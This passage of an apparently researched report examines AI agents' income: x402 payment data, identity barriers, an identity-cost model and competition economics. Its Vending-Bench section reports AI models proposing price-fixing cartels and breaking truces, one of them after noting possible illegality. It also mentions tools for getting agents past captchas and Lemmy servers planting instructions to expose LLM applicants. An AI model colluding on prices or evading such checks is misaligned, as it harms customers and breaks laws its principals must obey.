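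The typical seller earned much less than the average. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had received a payment, and their median lifetime income was $3.96. Only 97 had earned $100 or more. Two addresses that mass-produced listings from templates together held 77% of the catalogue but had earned only about $2,234.

Sellers outside the catalogue had similar results. Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 sellers on Base over 30 days, with average sales of $7.58. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports that the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August, although its count includes ordinary shops that accept the same kind of payment.

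Most sellers soon stop getting paid. Fewer than 6% of those that took a payment in July took another in August. But about three quarters of the 1,341 sellers with at least ten payments in July were still getting paid in August, as were nearly 97% of those with 1,000 or more. This is the most encouraging evidence that some services have regular customers, though regular payments can also come from a seller's own wallets.

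### Testing, self-payment and rewards

A blockchain records which wallet paid which, but not who controls either wallet or why the payment was made. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, many wallets first send money to themselves to test the system, and the share that go on to pay someone else quadrupled in six months. x402watch's *Wash Report* (2026) classified 11.2% of active buyers in May as testers and only 48.9% of payment volume as real.

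Tests cannot explain most of the artificial volume. Ling and colleagues studied all the x402 payments they could identify on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, a total of 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. They traced who funded each wallet and where the money paid to sellers went, then sorted the payments into three groups.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
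| To the same wallet, or within a fully closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Between linked wallets, with some money leaving the group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a wallet with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Almost all the self-payments came from three wallets in November 2025. They made 27 million payments and all stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest group of linked wallets, one funder supplied 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address returned 98% of the money to the funder.

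Ling and colleagues call only the first type fictitious. Payments between linked wallets might be for real work, for example when a company runs agents for its clients and pays itself. Genuine demand could therefore be as high as $20.3 million, which is the total without the fictitious payments. The lower bound is $187,861, the amount that sellers named in the catalogue received from wallets with no known link to them. Even these payments could come from undetected partners, and private services outside the catalogue could add to the total.

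People have an incentive to create artificial payments because public rankings order services by their number of payments, and some crypto projects use high payment counts to promote their tokens. Creating payments is nearly free because facilitators cover the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that these fees totaled about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or a quarter of a cent each. When the largest facilitator began charging per payment on 1 January 2026, activity had its largest sustained fall, though some of the biggest groups of wallets were also shutting down that month.

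Honest sellers also benefit from facilitators covering the network fee, which Bitquery calculates is about a fifth of a typical payment on Base. If facilitators passed this fee on, sellers of the cheapest services would lose much of their margin.

### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for x402 range from thousands of dollars to billions, mainly because they measure different things. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million, counting from May 2025. Copper's *Opening bell* takes public trackers' total of $52 million for Base and Solana, counting from October 2025, and estimates from it that genuine payments on Base came to about $29 million.

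| Source | What it measures | Period | Total | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | All signed USDC transfers on five blockchains | August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million without one contract |
| Hodge | Payments through known facilitators on three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Copper | Public trackers' totals for Base and Solana | Since October 2025 | $52 million | About $29 million, Base only |
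| Ling and colleagues | Payments through known facilitators on Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million |
| Visa | Adjusted x402 volume | Since May 2025 | Not given | $15.0 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Payments through known facilitators on Base | 30 days to 3 August 2026 | $639,049 | No filter for self-payment |

Bitquery's total is so large because other businesses use the same kind of signed transfer. One contract that moves USDC between blockchains handled 88% of the money. On the blockchain, an x402 payment looks like any other transfer of this kind, so *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) treats such counts as upper limits. Even for Base alone, Bitquery's August figure is $35.9 million, 56 times what Jin and colleagues found for roughly the month before. The two counted similar numbers of payments, but Jin and colleagues included only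 transfers through known facilitators, which excludes most of the large transfers.

Copper started from a different total than Ling and colleagues, but both removed about $23 million, nearly all of it self-payments from November. Artemis, a crypto data firm, filters more broadly and does not publish its full rules, in case people use them to avoid detection. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis marked an average of 64% of payments as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026. Outsiders can't check that figure, but it is in the same range as the other estimates.

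Whether x402 is growing also depends on the measure. Chainalysis's head of research expects exponential growth, and Grigera Naón cites a count that passed 138 million payments by the third quarter of 2026, but that count is cumulative, so it can never fall. The monthly value fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. Chainalysis's data on how people fund wallets are better evidence of real use. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received more money within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier.

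### Whose income the records show

Even payments between independent parties may not involve agents, since any script can use x402. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the remaining $25.6 million over 16 months, between 0.6% and 7.5% (roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million) appeared to come from agents. Both of Hodge's tests for agents require a buyer to pay varying amounts, so they miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price.

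The seller is even harder to identify. AgentMarketIndex lists services that agents can buy, and most of the sellers are people or firms offering data, software or other products. The fourth-largest service by value is a computer game's shop. So the 78 cents is better evidence of what software spends than of what agents earn.

ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* comes closer to measuring agents' own income. It counts 413,569 jobs that agents have done for other agents on Base and $1.0 million in payments between agents since counting began, or about $2.40 per job. The total averages about $850 for each of the 1,179 listed suppliers. These figures are also sales before costs, and the same person may own both the paying agent and the one doing the work.

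Blockchain records leave out agents that get paid through human accounts. For example, card sales by the OpenClaw agent Felix would not show up as x402 payments, yet Felix's reported lifetime revenue is more than twice the monthly value of all the services in AgentMarketIndex's snapshot.

### Money from speculators

Some agents have received far more from crypto speculators than any of these typical sellers earned. The best known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist and researcher, built to post on Twitter. In July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin as a grant, not as payment for anything it sold. That would cover a $20 daily budget for almost seven years.

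In October 2024, an anonymous person created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, based on a joke from Truth Terminal's posts. Supporters sent some tokens to the chatbot's wallet, and the chatbot promoted GOAT to its followers. Within weeks, the tokens in the wallet were worth over $1 million, and all GOAT tokens together were briefly worth more than $1 billion. But Ayrey held the wallet, so Truth Terminal could not have spent the money on its running costs without him.

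An agent that gets tokens for free does not need to be good at trading. But GOAT gave its buyers no service or share of any profits, so they could make money only by selling to someone who would pay more. Any money Truth Terminal's wallet gained from selling tokens would therefore come from speculators. The wallet's market value also overstated how much it could raise, because selling a large holding pushes the price down.

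Few agents could repeat this, because Truth Terminal was a novelty with a famous backer and an audience that predated the token. A thousand copies would compete for the same speculators' attention, and most of their tokens would probably go unsold.

Interest in new tokens can also fade quickly. Use of x402 first surged in October 2025, when people used it to buy a new token called PING. Ling and colleagues counted 175,234 paying wallets on Base that month, but only 14,581 in January 2026.

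## Earning and spending without a legal identity

A crypto wallet needs no identity check, so an agent can collect x402 payments without an owner. But those payments are small, and most clients pay in ordinary money through companies that want to know who they are paying. This shuts agents out, according to *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), because banks ask for a passport or social security number, card networks ask for a registered business with a tax number, and software can have none of these in its own right.

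### Following a dollar from client to server

Suppose a client pays an agent a dollar, and the agent wants to spend it on a server. At five points along the way, a company may ask for a legal person:

1. The marketplace where the client posts jobs wants a name on the account, and often an identity document.
2. Before it pays anyone, the marketplace usually wants a tax form with a taxpayer number.
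3. The bank or payment company that receives the payout has to know who owns the account.
4. If the agent wants to turn the dollar into cryptocurrency, the exchange runs its own identity check.
5. The cloud company that rents out the server wants a payment card in somebody's name, and may ask for documents too.

An agent could avoid the middle steps by earning and spending only cryptocurrency, as Qu and colleagues expect, but it would need clients willing to pay that way and a place to find them.

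### What stops agents in practice

Some agents never reach an identity check. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from a self-described agent called Tenner. Its operator had given it a server, a wallet containing $4.75, and 24 hours to bring the balance to $10. It was not allowed to borrow the operator's identity, forge documents, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

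After 20 hours, Tenner reported that identity checks had never blocked the agent, because other obstacles always stopped it first. Captchas, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, kept it off several social networks. GitHub rejected it because the agent's internet address belonged to a data centre. A forum deleted its post because the account was less than seven days old. Stripe, PayPal, Upwork and Fiverr would have taken about two days to pay out, which was longer than the experiment lasted.

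The two-day wait for payment was an obstacle because of the deadline. An agent with a month to spare could have waited, but it would then have had to tell Stripe who it was. Tenner's count of zero therefore doesn't show that identity checks are harmless.

Tenner also tried a job market for agents that required no identification. The market's advertised rewards were about twice the money it held to pay them. The only job that could have paid in time required a $13.27 stake, which Tenner didn't have, to compete for $10.50.

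Schneier accepts that a person may have been posing as an agent. The finance writer Patrick McKenzie reported a similar email in August from a self-described agent that said it had trouble getting paid. Its claims are also unconfirmed.

Other accounts, no better verified, describe the same obstacles. *Case File #0781*, about a company run by agents, reports that the agents built more than 13 working products but ran into identity checks at app stores and at Google's service for website owners, and that their marketing emails went to spam. In *Behind the Scenes*, an agent calls sign-ups its biggest bottleneck because a human had to step in for Reddit, Google Voice and X. The agent also says it spent its first week building infrastructure instead of selling, so sign-ups were probably not the only reason it had no revenue.

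The agent samiopenlife tried to earn money through five channels, all of which failed within 40 days. Only two of them, both publishing sites, closed its account. Neither gave a reason, so identity may have had nothing to do with the closures. The two job markets for agents let it in, but it lost every bid on one and got no work from the other.

The real-money trials give a better idea of what happens when identity is not an obstacle, because people supplied the accounts. Bottleneck Labs gave its seven agents checking accounts, Stripe accounts, email addresses and browsing tools meant to get past captchas, but the agents still earned nothing from customers.

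Even spending money from a verified account can be difficult. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent created a virtual card but could not retrieve its security code. When its session with a second card provider expired, it logged back in with the wrong email address, to an account with an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer but had no login for the bank. These were faults in the software and the set-up, and a person with the same accounts could have fixed most of them with a phone call.

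### The identity surcharge

The identity surcharge is the factor by which lacking a legal identity raises the income an agent needs to break even. Let f be the share of income that goes in conversion fees, z the share of payouts that platforms freeze and never release, and m the extra price the agent pays for computing. For every dollar that a verified rival spends on running costs, the unverified agent spends 1 + m. Of every dollar it earns, it keeps (1 − f)(1 − z). Therefore

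identity surcharge = (1 + m) / ((1 − f)(1 − z))

Suppose conversion costs 10%, platforms freeze 20% of payouts, and computing costs 25% more. The surcharge is then 1.25 / (0.9 × 0.8), or about 1.74. An agent on the $20 daily budget would need to earn about $243 a week instead of $140. That takes five $50 jobs instead of three. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Assumptions | Surcharge | Income needed per week |
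|---|---|---|
| All three costs as above | 1.74 | $243 |
| No conversion fees | 1.56 | $219 |
| No frozen payouts | 1.39 | $194 |
| No extra computing cost | 1.39 | $194 |
| Half of payouts frozen | 2.78 | $389 |
| 90% of payouts frozen | 13.9 | $1,944 |

Losing a fifth of its payouts to freezes raises the income an agent needs to cover its costs by 25%, as much as a 25% rise in the price of computing would. The income needed grows without limit as the frozen share approaches 100%. An agent that cannot open a payout account at all loses all its payouts, and no fall in token prices can make up for that.

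An agent that makes a profit on average can still run short of cash. If it does five jobs in a week and one payout is frozen, it receives $180 after conversion fees, and its costs are $175. If freezes are independent, at least two payouts will freeze in about one week in four, leaving the agent at least $40 short. It therefore needs a larger cash reserve than a verified agent with the same average profit.

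A surcharge that multiplies the agent's costs by 1.74 hardly matters when it competes with human workers. It would raise the cost of a work-hour from $3.60 to $6.25, while a software engineer costs $120 an hour. Under the half-life model, the longest job the agent could profitably take would shrink from 5.0 to about 4.2 time horizons. The surcharge matters much more when the agent competes with a verified agent running on the same model.

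### How large the surcharge might really be

The 10% conversion fee probably overstates the agent's disadvantage, because verified rivals also pay fees. Stripe's standard fee on a $50 payment is $1.75, or 3.5%. Accounting for this fee lowers the surcharge from 1.74 to 1.68. An agent that both earns and spends cryptocurrency may have almost no conversion costs, but a verified rival can also sell for cryptocurrency.

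Tax could cost an agent more than conversion. In the United States, a client that pays a contractor without a taxpayer number may have to withhold 24% for the tax authority. A verified contractor could later credit that money against a tax bill, but an agent cannot file a return, so it would lose the money. This loss alone would produce a surcharge of 1.32. Many marketplaces would refuse to pay the agent at all.

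The share of payouts frozen is the least certain input, and there seems to be no published rate for agents. Two of samiopenlife's five accounts were closed. If those five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the closure rate would be 5% to 85%. Using that range as the share of payouts frozen would give a surcharge of about 1.5 at the low end and more than 9 at the high end. The range may be misleading, because the two closed accounts were for publishing and samiopenlife does not report losing any money in them.

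The price of computing is also unclear. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API as sellers of inference that accept cryptocurrency, but do not compare their crypto and card prices. A premium of 25% would be hard to sustain, because any verified company could buy inference by card and resell it for cryptocurrency at a smaller markup. With no premium, the illustrative surcharge falls to 1.39.

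On favourable assumptions, with no conversion costs, no computing premium and 5% of payouts frozen, an agent's surcharge would be only 1.05. But the agent would have to depend on customers who pay in cryptocurrency, and there is very little to earn from them. The average service selling to software takes in about 78 cents a month.

The formula leaves out work that an agent can't get. If an agent needs five jobs a week to cover its running costs and the markets that accept it offer only two, it will fall short even if it keeps all its pay.

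### Accounts and cards for agents with owners

During 2026, several companies launched accounts that agents can use, and those described here require a verified owner. *The One-Prompt Business* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes accounts at Meow, which supplied the checking accounts in Bottleneck Labs' trials. An agent can sign up, confirm the email address and connect Stripe. A human then has to provide a social security number, a driving licence and a selfie, which takes three to five minutes. The human also has to decide what the agent may do with the money. By default, the agent can only view the account and ask permission to spend.

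The account also requires a registered company. Forming one through Stripe's service starts at $500, and the tax number takes one to two weeks to arrive. Arvanaghi estimates that an agent can do about 80% of the thinking involved in forming a company, but a person still has to file. These limits are more believable because the article is marketing for Meow, which would gain from advertising an account that needed no human.

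*AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, September 2026) describes Ant International's Account for Agent, a business account that agents can use within set permissions. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet uses ordinary Visa, Mastercard and American Express payment tokens for agents' purchases and adds a fingerprint check to every order, according to *OpenAI Fixed Agent Payments. Your Bot Firewall Is Now the Checkout Problem* (AI Founders, 2026). An agent with no owner to provide a fingerprint could not complete these orders.

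These products lower costs for agents with sponsors. Unverified agents pay no more than before, but they are at a greater disadvantage because their rivals now pay less.

### Know your agent

Sellers may refuse an agent that is able to pay. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan block agents that could pay in stablecoins. According to AI Founders, ChatGPT Wallet reduces the payment risk for shops, but their firewalls may still block the agent.

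Tenner complained that websites refused it in the same way whether or not it admitted to being an AI. Some websites now also set traps for bots. A second email to Schneier, also from a self-described agent, described a survey of servers on the discussion network Lemmy. Of the 257 servers that make new members fill in an application, eight had added instructions that a person would ignore but a language model might follow, which would reveal that the applicant was a bot.

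Banks and payment companies are trying to develop a more selective check called "know your agent", which would identify the person or company an agent works for and what it has permission to do. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reports two industry leaders' view that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. In June, PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) found that methods for checking agents had lagged behind interest in using them.

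PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026) reported in August that Hong Kong was starting to test ways of identifying agents that act for bank customers. Gordon's *Know your agent* (2026) describes banks and card networks racing to verify who or what is spending money. Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026) reports that by November, Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and the business payment companies BILL and Billtrust were running pilots.

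If the schemes work, they could make life harder for agents without owners. A shop that can't tell agents apart has to admit all of them or none, and if it blocks them all, it loses sales to agents with honest owners. Once it can recognise those agents, it can block the others at almost no cost. The surcharge for an unverified agent is measured relative to a verified one, so it rises when a website that used to block both starts to admit only the verified one.

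### Stablecoin and cloud rules

Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the level of the blockchain, but the company that issues the stablecoin USDC can freeze the USDC in any wallet. An agent's money is probably in a stablecoin, and nearly all x402 payments by value are in USDC. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order, and is due to take full effect by January 2027. An agent could hold bitcoin instead, but if bitcoin's price fell, the agent might not be able to pay for its server.

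The Act does not require every stablecoin holder to prove their identity, so agents keep their basic access to payments. But it makes their savings easier to seize once somebody has identified the wallet. Qu and colleagues suggest using this power to enforce court orders against agents that nobody owns.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Cloud companies cannot know which customers are foreign without asking, so the rule would probably affect domestic accounts too. A sponsored agent would use its owner's details, but an unsponsored one would have fewer places to buy computing and might pay more for it.

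| Development | Agent with an owner | Agent without an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent bank accounts and cards | Can earn and spend within limits | Cannot open one |
| Know-your-agent schemes | May get into sites that now block it | Becomes easier to exclude |
| Payments between crypto wallets | Available | Available |
| Freezing of stablecoins | Owner can contest a freeze | Has no legal standing to contest one |
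| Identity checks for cloud customers | Owner completes them | Loses access to some sellers |

Qu and colleagues doubt that central control can prevent self-funding agents, since an agent can move between providers and countries, but they expect central control to limit how many there are. That seems right as long as some sellers don't ask for identification, though an agent limited to those sellers can't shop around.

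### A willing human or a company

An agent could avoid most of these costs if a person let it use their name. The person would open the accounts, pass the identity checks and take a share of the income.

A verified agent with a $20 daily budget needs $7,300 a year. At the illustrative surcharge multiplier of 1.74, an unverified one needs about $12,700. If a person forms a company for $500 and takes 20% of the income, the agent needs ($7,300 + $500) / 0.8, or $9,750, in the first year. The person could take up to about 38% before the agent needed more income than it would without an identity. This assumes that the person's name removes the whole surcharge, but captchas and bot firewalls would still obstruct the agent.

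The cost of the person's time could change the result. Meow's default settings require a human to approve payments. If that took an hour a week at $25 an hour, it would cost $1,300 a year. The person might accept a share of the income instead, but 20% of $9,750 is $1,950, which is not much for someone who is also taking on the legal risk.

In return for the lower surcharge, the agent gives somebody the power to stop it. Bottleneck Labs, for example, controlled its agents' Stripe accounts, so it could cancel the invoices they sent to strangers. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements that give the human less control. In one, each agent keeps a private wallet for its running costs and passes on part of any surplus above a set balance. The human can't empty that wallet, but can still close any bank or marketplace account in their own name.

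The human might not use this power. Someone who earns $1,950 a year from an agent, and never looks at what it does, has a reason to leave it running. Legal liability would encourage them to be more careful. Xu expects sponsors who are fully liable for their agents to control them tightly, which would make the agents less independent but easier to stop.

Giving an agent its own company does not remove the need for a person either. *Naive AI Launches Autonomous AI Employees with Dedicated Infrastructure* (gentic.news) reports that the start-up Naive AI gives each of its AI workers an email address, a bank account and a legal entity. That would solve many practical problems, but Xu notes that shell companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. A bank that checks who is behind the company will expect to find a human.

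Changing the law could remove this dependence. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited legal status under which an agent could be sued or fined directly and required to carry insurance or post a bond. Xu similarly proposes a deposit that grows if the agent gets a bad reputation. Either system would replace the human guarantor with money paid in advance, and a new agent may have very little money. Tenner had $4.75 in its wallet, too little for the $13.27 stake on a single job.

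## Competition and the fall of earnings towards computing cost

An identity surcharge hardly matters to an agent that competes only with people. But if an agent can do a $50 job at a cost of $7, anyone with access to the same model can start another agent and charge less. When new sellers can join a market whenever it looks profitable, which economists call free entry, an agent's income should fall until it just covers its costs.

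### How entry removes the surplus

The argument has four steps:

1. A job pays more than it costs an agent to do, so the agents already doing it earn a surplus.
2. Owners start more agents to get a share of that surplus, or successful agents pay for copies of themselves.
3. The new agents need clients, so they charge less, and the older ones have to match them.
4. Entry stops when the price equals the cost of the marginal supplier, the most expensive supplier that clients still need.

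Suppose an agent costs $140 a week to run, as in the illustrative budget, and can complete 20 short jobs a week, so each job costs $7. Clients buy 1,000 jobs a week at $50 each, and another 100 for every dollar the price falls.

| Agents | Jobs sold per week | Price per job | Weekly surplus per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | $50 | $860 |
| 150 | 3,000 | $30 | $460 |
| 250 | 5,000 | $10 | $60 |
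| 265 | 5,300 | $7 | $0 |

Once the last agents arrive, no agent earns a surplus, including the first 50. Clients benefit instead, because they pay $7 for work that used to cost $50. An agent that found a way to do the job for $5 would make $2 each time, but only until its rivals learned to do the same.

Start-up costs keep the price slightly higher. If it costs $500 to start an agent that runs for 50 weeks, the agent has to earn an extra $10 a week to repay it, and entry stops when the price falls to $7.50 instead of $7.

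The example assumes that all agents do equally good work, that clients care only about price, and that new agents can buy computing as cheaply as the old ones did.

### Copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) applies this argument to uploads, which are computer models of particular people's brains that behave as those people would. One upload is a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy might earn that much even if it first had to repay a loan for its own hardware.

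While wages stay high, an uploaded contract lawyer keeps agreeing to be copied. Wages for contract lawyers therefore fall towards the lowest income that any such upload would accept, and many of the lawyers still working could be copies of her. A few willing uploads are enough, since each can be copied any number of times.

Hanson assumes that uploads arrive before other human-level AI, that copying is fast and cheap, that lenders will finance it, and that nobody forcibly prevents it. He expects some delay, because people learn most jobs by working alongside others and a labour market can absorb only so many newcomers at once. He also thinks a large family of copies might do badly at creative work, because its members think alike. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a society of such copies, with wages close to the cost of running a mind.

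The argument applies even better to AI agents than to uploads, because an agent needs only enough income to cover its running costs, while an upload would rather not exist if its income fell below some minimum.

On a mailing list in July 2000, someone asked whether copying would push the cost of labour down to the cost of hardware and energy. Hanson (2000) replied that it would, once enough competitors had entered, and that the same is true of any innovation everyone can use.

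The fall in earnings may come late. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only a few jobs and make human workers more productive at the rest, so wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the argument to digital minds of any kind. If employers can copy a worker for the price of hardware and electricity, they have little reason to pay much more than that for its work. This assumes that many digital minds compete, rather than one controlling the economy. Bostrom allows an exception for work that customers prefer a human to do, but this would not help an AI agent earn more.

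### Wages tied to the price of computing

Recent economics reaches a similar limit without copied minds. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power. In the long run,

wage ≤ price of computing × computing needed to replace the work

If people earned more than the cost of the computing needed to do their work, employers would save money by using computers instead. Where people and computers do the same work, wages equal that cost. Some work that the economy can grow without, perhaps crafts or hospitality, may stay with people, but it pays less than the computing needed to do it would cost.

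Suppose the best agent needs two chip-hours for a job and a chip rents for $3 an hour. Competition then limits the pay for that job to $6, whether a person or an agent does it. A person paid $6 would have it to live on, while the best agent would spend it all on chip rental. An agent that needed three chip-hours would lose $3.

People have some protection from competition that an inefficient agent lacks. A person's working time can't be turned into computing power, so it makes sense to use it even if a computer could do the same job faster. An agent runs on rented chips, which their owner can always rent to a more efficient agent instead.

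Restrepo assumes that developers will eventually learn how to replace all human work, that the supply of computing will grow without limit, and that markets are fully competitive. The model includes no dates. In the meantime, people whose work computers can't yet do may earn large premiums, which disappear once all their tasks can be automated. The model also leaves out the obstacles that have stopped most agents so far, such as finding clients and opening a bank account.

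Economists disagree about what the limit would mean for people. Restrepo finds that total wages would end up at least as high as before AI if labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Epoch AI expects land and energy to become the main constraints in the long run, and considers it highly plausible that human wages would then fall too low to live on. In either case, an agent that rents its computing and has no other advantage would earn no more than it costs to run.

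### Priced out of a profitable market

An unowned agent, meaning one with no legal person behind it, can fail well before this process ends. With the illustrative surcharge of 1.74, its costs in the example are $243 a week, or about $12 per job. When 250 agents compete and the price is $10, an owned agent still makes $60 a week, but an unowned one loses $43. Because owned agents are still profitable, their owners keep starting more of them until the price falls to its final level of $7, where the unowned agent loses $103 a week.

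A smaller surcharge would only delay the problem. At 1.05, the figure under favourable assumptions, the unowned agent loses $7 a week at the final price. It could cover this loss from savings for a long time, but it would have nothing to spend on a copy.

To break even at a price of $7 with a surcharge that multiplies its costs by 1.74, the agent would have to do the job for about 43% less than its rivals before the surcharge. A better method could make that possible, but an owned agent could copy the method and still have the lower cost.

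Owners can start new agents quickly to meet demand. If owned agents still could not meet all of it, the price would have to be high enough to cover the unowned agent's higher costs. Import AI predicts that companies with few or no human workers will take over parts of the economy. These companies would have legal identities, so they could sell the same work without the unowned agent's extra costs.

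Clients are potential competitors too. A client who can get the same result from a chatbot in a few minutes has no reason to pay an agent much more than the tokens cost.

### What happened to human freelancers

Human freelancers have already had to compete with language models. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers in occupations exposed to language models, such as writing, with those in less exposed ones, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, exposed freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5.2% less, relative to the others, so their average job probably paid about 3% less.

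*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that writing and coding job posts on a large freelancing platform fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills.

Both studies subtract the change in a less exposed group from the change in the exposed group. This removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring. But if writers respond by moving into less exposed work, they increase competition there, and the comparison understates the total harm to freelancers.

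The results fit the free-entry argument's prediction that prices will fall, but they don't show how far. A 5% drop in earnings leaves freelancers' pay far above the cost of tokens. Both studies cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release, when a person still had to turn a chatbot's answers into finished work. Agents that can complete whole projects could have a much larger effect.

The fall in job posts may hurt agents more than the fall in pay. An agent can respond to lower pay by charging less, but it has nothing to bid on if clients have stopped posting jobs because they now do the work with a chatbot.

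### Price wars and cartels in a simulation

Vending-Bench Arena gives some evidence of how agents behave when they compete with each other. In this version of Andon Labs' vending simulation, each model runs its own machine at the same location. The models can trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one only on its own balance.

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran three models alone and then against each other.

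| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance in the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Competition cut the models' combined balance by 22%. The balances are averages of only six solo runs and four Arena games, so luck could explain some of the differences between models.

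All three still made large profits, partly because nobody else could enter. GPT-6 Sol used only about $104 of inference in a simulated year alone, and GPT-6 Astra used $810, far below the earlier rough estimate of up to $7,300. Under the free-entry argument, if anyone could add a machine, more would arrive until GPT-6 Sol's profit of about $10,000 had shrunk to little more than its inference bill.

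Even a few sellers can push prices down quickly. In an earlier game, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that they all charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

If the three sellers had shared 300 sales equally at $2.15, each would have made a profit of $65. If customers always chose the cheapest machine, a seller that made all 300 sales at $2.14 would have made $192. Each rival would then have had the same reason to charge $2.13, and so on down towards $1.50.

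Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, but didn't keep to them for long. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke 11 truces, against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It once recognised that price-fixing could violate US competition law, but later suggested price floors and dividing up the products.

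Some cartels did raise prices. In an earlier Arena test, Claude Opus 4.6 helped form one that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In a simulated auction described in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a DeepSeek model acting as a seller with a cost of 65 proposed that no seller accept less than 66.

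The tendency to collude varies between models. Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier models did, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

A cartel could help an unowned agent that stayed outside it. If the owned agents in the earlier example agreed to charge $15, the unowned agent could charge $14 and make nearly $2 per job. But the high price would also attract owned agents from outside the cartel, which could charge much less. The Arena has no such outsiders, so it probably makes cartels look more durable than they would be in an open market.

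### What could keep prices above cost

A seller with scarce skills can earn more than its costs, but a skill isn't scarce if it comes with a model anyone can use. Hong at Epoch AI found that current models still can't do some work. People who can do that work may earn a premium for it, but an agent running on one of those models can't.

Sometimes only one public model is good enough for a job. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks, and they test models in fields where the best ones matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Agents might earn more in these fields, but the model's developer could take much of the surplus by raising its token price.

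Competition between AI developers limits how much they can charge. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that both companies were releasing cheaper models to keep customers from switching to Chinese rivals. Lower token prices reduce every agent's costs, however, so if new agents could enter the market freely, clients would eventually get most of the saving.

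A reputation is harder to copy than a skill. Hanson suggests that large numbers of standardised workers could have an advantage in building a reputation, presumably because a client who has hired one copy knows what to expect from the next. A company could sell thousands of agents' work under one name, whereas an unowned agent may lose all its reviews if a marketplace closes its account. Hui and colleagues found no evidence that a good record protected human freelancers from the effects of ChatGPT, and some signs that the best freelancers lost more than others.

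Private data can also protect an agent from competition. An agent that has worked for a client for months may know the client's files and preferences, which a new agent would have to learn. If explaining everything to a new agent would cost the client $5, the current one can charge up to $12 when the market price is $7. The unowned agent in the example needs $12.15, so it would still be 15 cents short.

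New kinds of work can be profitable until others notice them. An unowned agent among the first 50 in the example would make $757 a week. If the price held for four weeks, the agent would earn about $3,000, enough to pay its costs for another 12 weeks while it looked for something new. If profit opportunities decay over time, as Qu and colleagues expect, it would have to keep looking.

But other agents can look for new work too. If searching is profitable, more of them will do it, and each discovery will stay profitable for less time. The average return on searching should then fall towards its cost, though a lucky agent could still build up a large reserve.

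### Taxes, refused work and dearer computing

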